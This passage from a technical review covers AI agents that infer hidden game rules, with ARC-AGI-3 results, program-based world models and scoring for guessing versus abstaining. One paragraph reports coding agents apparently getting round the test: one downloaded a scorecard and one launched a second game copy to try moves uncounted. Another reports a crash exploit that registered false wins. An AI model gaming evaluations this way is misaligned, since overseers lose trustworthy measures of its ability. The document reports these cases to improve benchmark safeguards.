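def mismatches(rule):
    return [r for r in log if rule(r[0], r[1]) != r[2]]
```

Insertion predicts all four reactions correctly, while plain joining gets three wrong. A search can then simulate reactions with `insert` until one makes the target, ACB, without using the real reactor.

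An agent that works this way repeats a loop:

1. The harness adds each real result to the log.
2. It runs the program on every logged action and compares the predictions with the results.
3. If any prediction is wrong, the agent sees the mismatches and repairs the program, and the harness checks it again.
4. Once the program reproduces the log, the agent searches inside it for actions that reach the goal. If it finds none, it chooses an experiment.
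5. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first result that differs from the prediction.

A program can pass the check and still be wrong. In all four logged reactions the second string is no longer than the first, so the log fits both a rule that puts the second string into the first and a rule that puts the shorter string into the longer. Entering A and then BC would distinguish them, because the first rule gives ABC and the second gives BAC.

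### The design of ARC-AGI-3

Most of the evidence on such agents comes from ARC-AGI-3, whose games have no stated rules or goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use a subset of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. There are 25 public games and 110 harder private ones.

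The score rewards using few actions. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Reasoning and running code don't lower the score, so an agent can score higher by trying its plans in a program first.

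Ten members of the public tried each game, and h is roughly the median count among those who finished the level. Because h excludes people who gave up, a score of 100% is well above typical human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

### From under 1% to 100%

Frontier models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The table shows how official scores rose from there.

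| Date | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long records.

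Neither harness requires the model to write a program, but ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up to track the state and plan its moves. So a strong model may keep an explicit, fairly precise hypothesis without being told to. More reasoning also made the standard runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions. It scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort.

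The newest results come from a competition whose winning entries can run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on one graphics card. Its agents kept confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices.

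### Three agents built around a program

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write a Python model of each game, including code that draws the predicted screen, and check it against past observations. Codex played each public game once. With GPT-5.5 it finished 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.1%, and with GPT-5.4 it finished 8 and scored 41.3%.

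Results varied a lot between games. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed early to a wrong program and kept refining it instead of considering alternatives. If so, writing the hypothesis as a program doesn't remove the danger that He and colleagues saw with wrong hypotheses in prose. The agent could also bypass the program, since it had direct access to the game.

Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, closed that route. Their harness blocks every action until the program reproduces the entire log. The program has two parts, one that predicts the next grid and one that decides whether a grid is a win:

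```
step(grid, action) -> grid
goal_reached(grid) -> bool
```

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin completed 179 of the 183 public levels and scored 93.3%. The same model in ordinary Codex completed 148 levels and scored 61.1%. The paper also says the model scored 7.8% when it played directly, but that is its official score on private games. OpenAI's figure for the public games is 13.3%. NVIDIA (2026) presents a similar increase, from 30% to 100%, for its own harness with Claude Opus 5, and that 30% also matches an official score on private games.

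Twin used about half as many actions as ordinary Codex (11,614 against 22,224) but 2.4 times as many tokens. That's worthwhile when saving actions matters more than saving tokens, as it does at the door in the Escape Room.

The third agent, *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), leaves more to the model's judgment. It provides tools for replaying the log and searching inside the program, and the model decides when to use them. The harness still stops any plan at its first wrong prediction. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its usual coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. Three other configurations gained between 34 and 41 points.

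Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games that resemble RULEARN more closely. In one game, the agent asks whether strings of its choice satisfy a hidden rule, then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each wrong answer. The table compares Schema with a basic harness on the 21 public games, both running GPT-6 Astra.

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
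|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 games won | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

At medium effort, Schema lost 34 lives and the basic harness lost 96. Schema's agent more often ran extra queries to separate competing rules before answering. These results are the most direct evidence here that a checked program reduces wrong answers, although Schema's tools and files may have helped too. Schema's advantage shrank from eight games to two as the model reasoned more.

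### What the program itself adds

Ordinary Codex has none of Twin's parts, so we can't tell from the 32-point gap between them which part mattered. In a follow-up from July 2026, Rodionov added the parts one at a time. The first version of the agent had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program. The third also received regular prompts to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The fourth also had to reproduce past observations exactly, with ready-made templates and checking tools. The table gives scores on the 25 public games.

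| Model and effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | | | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | | | 98.8% |

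Requiring a program without checking it did not clearly help in any of the four settings, and with GPT-5.5 the text version did better both times. Agents in the text version could still run Python and write throwaway scripts, so the comparison tests only whether maintaining a program helps.

The full version scored highest in every setting, but it led the text version by only 2 to 13 points and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens in the main study. Several of these gaps could be due to chance, because each score comes from one play per game. In one run, the full version scored under 5% on a game where the text version scored over 90%, and a failure like that lowers the average by almost 4 points. But if the four versions were equally good, the full one would lead in all four main settings only once in 256 times, so its advantage is probably real, though its templates and tools may account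 for some of it.

The model affected scores more than the version did. The average score across the four versions rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort.

Zeng and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed parts of Schema. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
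| Prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of the log | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| No stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

The agent did worse when it wrote its hypothesis as a program and nobody checked the predictions during play than when it wrote the hypothesis in prose. In LS20, the agent with the unchecked program assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of its actions came after a wrong prediction in the same plan. The comparison covers only ten games and has no measure of spread, so the order of the three middle scores means little, but the gap between the complete version and the last one is large.

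GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games in several of these studies, which allows a rough comparison of what else contributed.

| Set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | OpenAI | 13% |
| Reasoning kept, long records summarized | OpenAI | 38% |
| Ordinary Codex, with files and code | Skoutnev and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues | 57–62% |
| Codex with a required written description | Rodionov | 92–96% |
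| Twin | Skoutnev and colleagues | 93% |
| Schema | Zeng and colleagues | 92–97% |
| Codex with a program, simplification and replay | Rodionov | 99% |

Better memory accounts for about 25 points, and a coding agent adds roughly 20 more. But an agent that only had to describe the game in words scored more than 30 points higher than ordinary Codex, about the same as Twin. Much of the program's apparent benefit may therefore come from keeping an explicit hypothesis in any form.

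That step isn't a controlled comparison, though. Rodionov's harness also prompted the agent after each level and had it explain every lost attempt. If the agent had spent more than 50 further actions on a level before losing, another prompt told it to look for overlooked evidence and form a new hypothesis. Scores also depend on the action limit. Skoutnev and colleagues cite a system, PRO-LONG, that scored 76.1% with a limit of 500 actions and 94.6% with a limit of 2,000. The missing experiment would compare ordinary Codex with and without an instruction to keep a description of the rules, with everything else the same.

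A program may help more when the record grows long. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, Zeng and colleagues compared Schema's program with the notes of a version that wrote prose instead. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines and the notes had 6,133. The Schema agent learned early that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every step went as predicted. This is one case from one long run, but 6,133 lines of prose would be hard to search for the right rule.

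### Programs that fit every observation and are still wrong

Skoutnev and colleagues checked how well Twin's finished programs predicted the results of actions that the agent could have taken but didn't. The programs were exactly right on 99.4% of recorded transitions and right on 70.1% of 20,790 untried ones.

The worst case was a game called wa30. The program for this game reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions but only 9.9% of the untried ones, so it had mostly memorized what had happened. Twin still completed every level. As with the children who opened every box, neither a perfect replay nor a win shows that an agent has found the rule.

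The 70.1% is a harsh measure, because one wrong cell out of 4,096 makes the whole prediction count as wrong. In a game called cd82, the program failed on 43% of untried actions, but nearly all the errors were in a progress bar along the bottom edge. A more practical test is whether plans made in the program work in the real game. A search inside the finished programs, started six actions before the end of each of 174 completed levels, found plans for 107 levels, and 82 of those plans won in the real game. The same search run in the real game found a win for 159 levels.

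A builder can measure this problem without knowing the true rule. The harness has to record the program's prediction before each new action and count how often that prediction is right the first time an action is tried in a given state. Twin's predictions were right in 79% of 10,392 such cases. A program that only memorizes will score badly no matter how well it replays the log. Simplification prompts address the same weakness by instructing the agent to remove lists of special cases.

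The opposite error is also possible, because requiring an exact match is too strict for some environments. Skoutnev and colleagues assume that the same action in the same visible state always has the same result. Where the right action sometimes fails, as with the keys and boxes, the program has to predict probabilities, and the harness has to measure how likely the record is under those predictions instead of checking for an exact match.

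### Whether the public games test exploration

Nearly all the scores for program-writing agents come from the 25 public games. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, argues that these games don't distinguish intelligent exploration from trivial tricks, because each can be beaten with a blind action, a few probes or one action repeated up to 200 times.

The evidence for this is weak. Liew reports winning 18 of the games with a click that had empty coordinates, which crashed the game software and made it report a win. Liew identifies this as a fault in the library, not a solution. The wins by repetition are also hard to believe. In one, the agent reportedly won LS20, a key-matching game with seven levels, by pressing the same button 129 times. The four games that Liew's own agent solved must have scored 132% each to produce its average, but the official maximum is 100% per game. Liew's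 random agent solved none of the 25 games in 200 actions each.

The official checks suggest the opposite. *ARC-AGI-3* describes runs of a million random actions, which should not complete any level after the first. In LS20, a random player had a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level, which is meant to be easy.

A better reason for caution is that designers can fit a harness to games they have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. None of the ARC-AGI-3 scores for Rodionov's agents, Twin or Schema come from private games.

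It is less clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the public games in training. Skoutnev and colleagues say that its training data ends in February 2026, a month before the full public set appeared, but three games had been public since a preview in July 2025.

Coding agents bring another risk, because they can look for answers outside the game. In an early version of Rodionov's harness, one agent appears to have found the game's real name and downloaded a scorecard or related material. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could have tried moves without having them counted. Rodionov discarded those runs, removed the names, blocked the internet and made the server refuse a second copy. Without similar safeguards, a coding agent's score on a hidden-rule test may not show that it inferred the rule.

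### The goal is harder to check than the rules

Every action tests a program's rules for how the game works, but the agent can confirm its rule for winning only by completing a level. RULEARN mostly avoids this problem by giving the agent its goal. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent with a perfect simulator may still not know the goal.

Twin handles this by searching its program for reachable states that look like progress, such as one where a colour disappears or a new one appears. The agent writes a rule for the goal based on the best candidate. The rule has to be false for every grid seen so far, since none of them was a win. The harness then carries out the shortest plan to the candidate, and there are three possible outcomes:

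- The level ends, which confirms the goal.
- The game reaches the predicted state and nothing happens, which eliminates that candidate.
- A prediction fails on the way. This shows an error in the rules but says nothing about the goal.

Keeping the last two apart matters for any agent that tests a rule and a goal at once, because an agent that dropped its goal after every failed plan would often drop a correct one.

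The first goal the agent committed to was correct on 156 of the 179 levels that Twin completed. This overstates how well the agent guesses an unfamiliar goal, because at most 25 of those levels were the first in their game. On the rest, the agent had the program carried over from earlier levels and had already seen a win in the same game.

Twin failed to finish two games, and in both the goal was hard to work out. In sp80, the program predicted 92.3% of results correctly, but the agent never worked out how to win the sixth level. In sc25, a hidden countdown meant that each possible goal took many actions to test, and Twin used 647 of its 701 actions on the fourth level. Ordinary Codex scored higher on sc25 by trial and error, with 44.8% against Twin's 32.7%.

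## Deciding whether to answer, test again or abstain

An agent is rarely certain of its rule, so it has to choose whether to answer, run another test or admit that it doesn't know. Its choice depends not only on its hypothesis but also on which of these options the harness offers and how each one is scored.

### Prompts that demand an answer

RULEARN gives an agent no way to say that it doesn't know the rule. At each step, the prompt lists the available actions with the instruction "You MUST select one of the provided actions". If none seems reasonable, the agent must pick the most practical one. An agent that chooses to enter a code then gets a second prompt for the password, in square brackets, with no option to leave it blank or return to the list. The IDEA agent can revise its hypothesis instead of acting, but it can't leave the rule open either, because the harness requires a hypothesis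 before the first action.

Abstaining wouldn't help the agent, because He and colleagues count each puzzle as either solved or failed. When Llama-3 70B entered 289, the door's feedback still allowed 64 codes. If the agent had no idea which was right, entering any one of them gave it about a 1.6% chance of being right, while refusing to enter a code gave it no chance. Guessing was therefore reasonable, but inventing a reason for the guess was not, even though the prompt had asked for one.

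The prompts probably don't fully explain the arbitrary codes. He et al. showed human participants the same prompts with an added overview of their task, but people still tended to hold back when unsure. Running the same galleries with and without the option to reply "I don't know the rule yet" could show how many arbitrary codes come from the set-up.

### Scoring that favours a guess

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the agent's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

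p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while abstaining earns 0. Guessing is better whenever p is above zero, however small it is.

A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a mistake make guessing worthwhile only above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence, respectively. Rewarding abstention has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a mistake earns nothing, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

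In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, where an agent's software repair either passes the tests or fails. On such benchmarks, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

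The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues also had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

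This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. The finetuning experiments on unfamiliar questions give more direct evidence, because the training reward determined whether those models guessed or abstained. But benchmarks may not be the main source of the reward for guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and pass that preference on to the models trained on their ratings.

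Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday that it hasn't seen often enough. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. An agent can, however, work out a hidden rule from the results of its actions, so the argument about incentives is more relevant to RULEARN.

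Some researchers think hallucination can't be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must disagree with the truth on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible if the proof counts an abstention as a disagreement with the truth, since a model that can't answer every question correctly can still abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

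### Eleusis and the price of a wrong guess

In Hugging Face's version of Eleusis, the player can decline to guess, and wrong guesses cost points. The player holds 12 cards, plays one each turn to test the secret rule, and may also guess the rule on any turn. Each model played all 26 rules three times with different starting hands and deck orders, for a total of 78 rounds of up to 30 turns. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, the first version of the study, gives the score as

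score = (31 − turns elapsed) − 2 × wrong guesses.

A player who names the rule after 12 turns and one wrong guess scores 19 − 2 = 17. The round ends early if the score drops to zero.

To grade a guess, a second model translates it into code, and a simulation checks whether the code accepts the same cards as the true rule from that point on. If the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, "only red cards" counts as correct, because the true rule can never accept a black card after that.

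The scoring determines how sure a player should be before guessing. Let p be the probability that its current rule is right. Compared with waiting one turn, guessing now saves 1 point if the rule is right and costs 2 if it is wrong, so the average gain is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2.

This is positive when p is above two thirds. That threshold applies only to a choice between guessing now and waiting one turn, and it assumes that the extra turn would expose a wrong rule. If the player would otherwise wait k turns, a correct guess saves k points, and the threshold becomes 2/(k + 2). A player who would otherwise wait four turns should guess when p is above one third. If waiting wouldn't expose a wrong rule, it only delays the same gamble.

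### Overconfident and overcautious models

On every turn, the model had to state its current rule and its confidence from 0 to 10, where 7 meant a 70% chance of being right. Hugging Face checked the rule whenever the confidence was 5 or higher, even if the model didn't guess. When models stated 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, a guess loses 1.4 points on average compared with waiting a turn. GPT-5.2 Pro was much better calibrated, and slightly underconfident when it stated 80% or 90%.

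The gap may look larger than it is because the check counts turns, not rounds. When a model states a correct rule with 80% confidence, it often goes on to make a guess that ends the round, so the correct rule may count only once. But a model can state a wrong rule with the same confidence for many turns, and each turn counts as another error.

Some of the overconfidence probably comes from unnecessary conditions that happen to fit the evidence. In one round, the true rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this pattern, but its proposed rule also required spades in odd positions and diamonds in even ones, and limited how often each rank could appear. All the cards accepted so far fit the suit conditions, which the model could easily have taken as confirmation. The rank limit was already wrong, because it allowed only two nines and the game had accepted three.

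Most models guessed only when their stated confidence was 80% or more, which is stricter than the two-thirds threshold. This partly made up for their overconfidence, but most still guessed too readily. The table compares four of the 15 models. Its last column shows the study's boldness index, which is the points lost on wrong guesses minus the points lost by waiting.

| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Turns waited after finding the rule | Boldness index |
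|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 4.6 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 0.28 | 3.5 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | about 1 | about 2 | about 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Hugging Face suggests about half a wrong guess per round as a reasonable balance, since that loses as much as one turn of waiting. Most models made more wrong guesses than that and waited about one turn or less. This is only a rule of thumb, because making the two losses equal doesn't necessarily minimize their total.

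GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth on score. To separate finding a rule from knowing when to commit to it, Hugging Face rescored the same games, giving a model credit on the first turn that its tentative rule was right, whether or not it guessed, with no penalty for wrong rules. GPT-5.2 Pro gained more than 6 points under this scoring, while Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash at low effort gained less than 3.

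Waiting too long and guessing too often can both lead to a large gain. In Louapre's version, GPT-5.2, which had waited too long, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had guessed too often, each gained more than 4 points. No player could achieve the whole gain, because it can't know that its rule is right until it has ruled out the alternatives. Some of GPT-5.2 Pro's 4.6 turns were therefore probably useful tests. The no-stakes score also gives full credit to a model that names the right rule once and then drops it.

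The study used a single prompt and had no human players, so it doesn't show whether better instructions would fix the timing or whether people would do better. Its models are also at least a generation old.

### Whether models abstain when they can

Giving a model the option to abstain doesn't ensure that it will. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 models 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions with "I don't know" as one of the answers. No model chose it under any of the five penalties for wrong answers, though the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 25 points, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time averages 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 points per question, so it would score higher by never answering. Some models did abstain on harder, graduate-level science questions, and GPT-4o did so about 21% of the time under the highest penalty.

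Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of offering models the option to abstain from the effect of changing the credit for abstaining. Moon gave models 500 short factual questions and told them to abstain if they were less than a certain percentage sure, with that percentage as the credit for abstaining. Half of the prompts also had a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The main group was 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives abstention rates for this group and three larger models.

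| Model | Rule only, 50% threshold | Rule only, 90% threshold | With "I abstain" line, 50% | With "I abstain" line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 small models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

A model that followed the scoring rule would abstain more at a 90% threshold than at 50%, but the threshold made almost no difference. The extra line had a large effect, raising the small models' abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt had no scoring rule. A builder who adds an "I don't know" option and sees fewer wrong answers therefore can't conclude that the agent is weighing its evidence. It may just be using the reply suggested in the prompt.

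The small models also abstained on questions they could have answered. With the line and a 50% threshold, they answered only 7% of the questions. Moon then made them answer everything, asked them how likely each answer was to be correct, and adjusted these estimates to match their actual accuracy. The adjusted estimate was above 50% for 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right.

Larger models seem to respond more to the stakes, but not enough. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. According to *EARS* (2026), even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain on the benchmark AbstentionBench.

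Training can make a model's decision to abstain depend on irrelevant wording in the prompt. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, using examples at 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 75%, the model answered only 1% of questions. When the prompt also told it to keep its reply to a few words, it answered over 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model's choices more consistent, but the instruction to keep replies short still made it answer almost every question.

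Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that a model answers in one turn, but *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that use tools. Some of its tasks become impossible, harmful or unjustified by the evidence only after the agent has started, and the benchmark distinguishes mistakes that only misinform from actions that the agent can't undo. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces a similar decision about whether to answer or abstain, but it can often run another test first, which a model answering a factual question can't do.

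### Adding a test to the choice

An agent has more reason to set a high threshold for answering when it can test again. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 and abstaining earns 0. A further test deducts 0.1 points and reveals for certain whether the agent's rule is right, and the agent then answers or abstains. The table gives the average score for each choice.

| Probability that the rule is right | Answer now | Test first | Abstain now | Best choice |
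|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.80 | −0.05 | 0 | Abstain |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | Test |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | Test |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0 | Answer |

Without the test, the agent should answer when it is more than 75% confident. With the test available, it should test when its confidence is between 10% and about 97%. Real tests are less conclusive, which narrows this range, and some carry a much larger penalty. In the Escape Room, for example, an agent that enters a third wrong code loses everything it has learned about the current code.

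A builder can give the agent this choice as follows:

1. **Separate tests from answers.** The agent labels each action as one or the other. For a test, it writes down beforehand what different results would mean, so that a probe doesn't look like a guess. Where the environment treats every entry as an answer, as the gallery door does, the label at least keeps the transcript honest.
2. **Ask for a tentative rule and a confidence every turn.** The Eleusis format keeps these apart from the decision to guess, so the agent can state an idea without committing to it.
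3. **Offer abstention by name and state the price of a mistake.** The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a mistake. Answering is then worthwhile when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or above 70%. After "I don't know", the model still gives its best guess, which the harness can record without acting on it.
4. **Compare stated confidence with outcomes.** The builder runs the agent on puzzles with known rules and counts how often it is right at each level of confidence. If 80% has meant 20%, the harness should treat it as 20%. It's better to count each puzzle once, so that one stubborn mistake doesn't dominate.
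5. **Let the harness apply the threshold.** It allows an answer only when the corrected confidence is high enough, and otherwise asks for a test or accepts an abstention.

The fifth step is useful because models often don't act on the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compared models' actual scores with what they would have earned by following their stated confidence. Moon reports that in that study the models' abstention hardly changed with the penalty, and that applying a threshold afterwards raised their scores. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds the threshold a model actually uses by fitting a curve that relates the model's confidence to how often it abstains, adjusted for difficulty. The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

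The correction has to come from similar puzzles. When Moon adjusted the small models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the models scored worse at a 75% threshold than if they had always abstained. More data also helped OLMo 3, for which a correction based on 100 questions did worse than always abstaining and one based on 200 did slightly better. Someone building an agent for a new environment may have no solved puzzles of the right kind, and a stated confidence of 80% is then little evidence that the rule is right.

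In that case, an abstention is most useful if it includes what the agent has learned. *EARS* treats a specialized agent's abstention as a signal to the rest of a larger system. In a hidden-rule puzzle, the agent could list the rules that still fit and the test that would separate them, so a person or another agent can continue.
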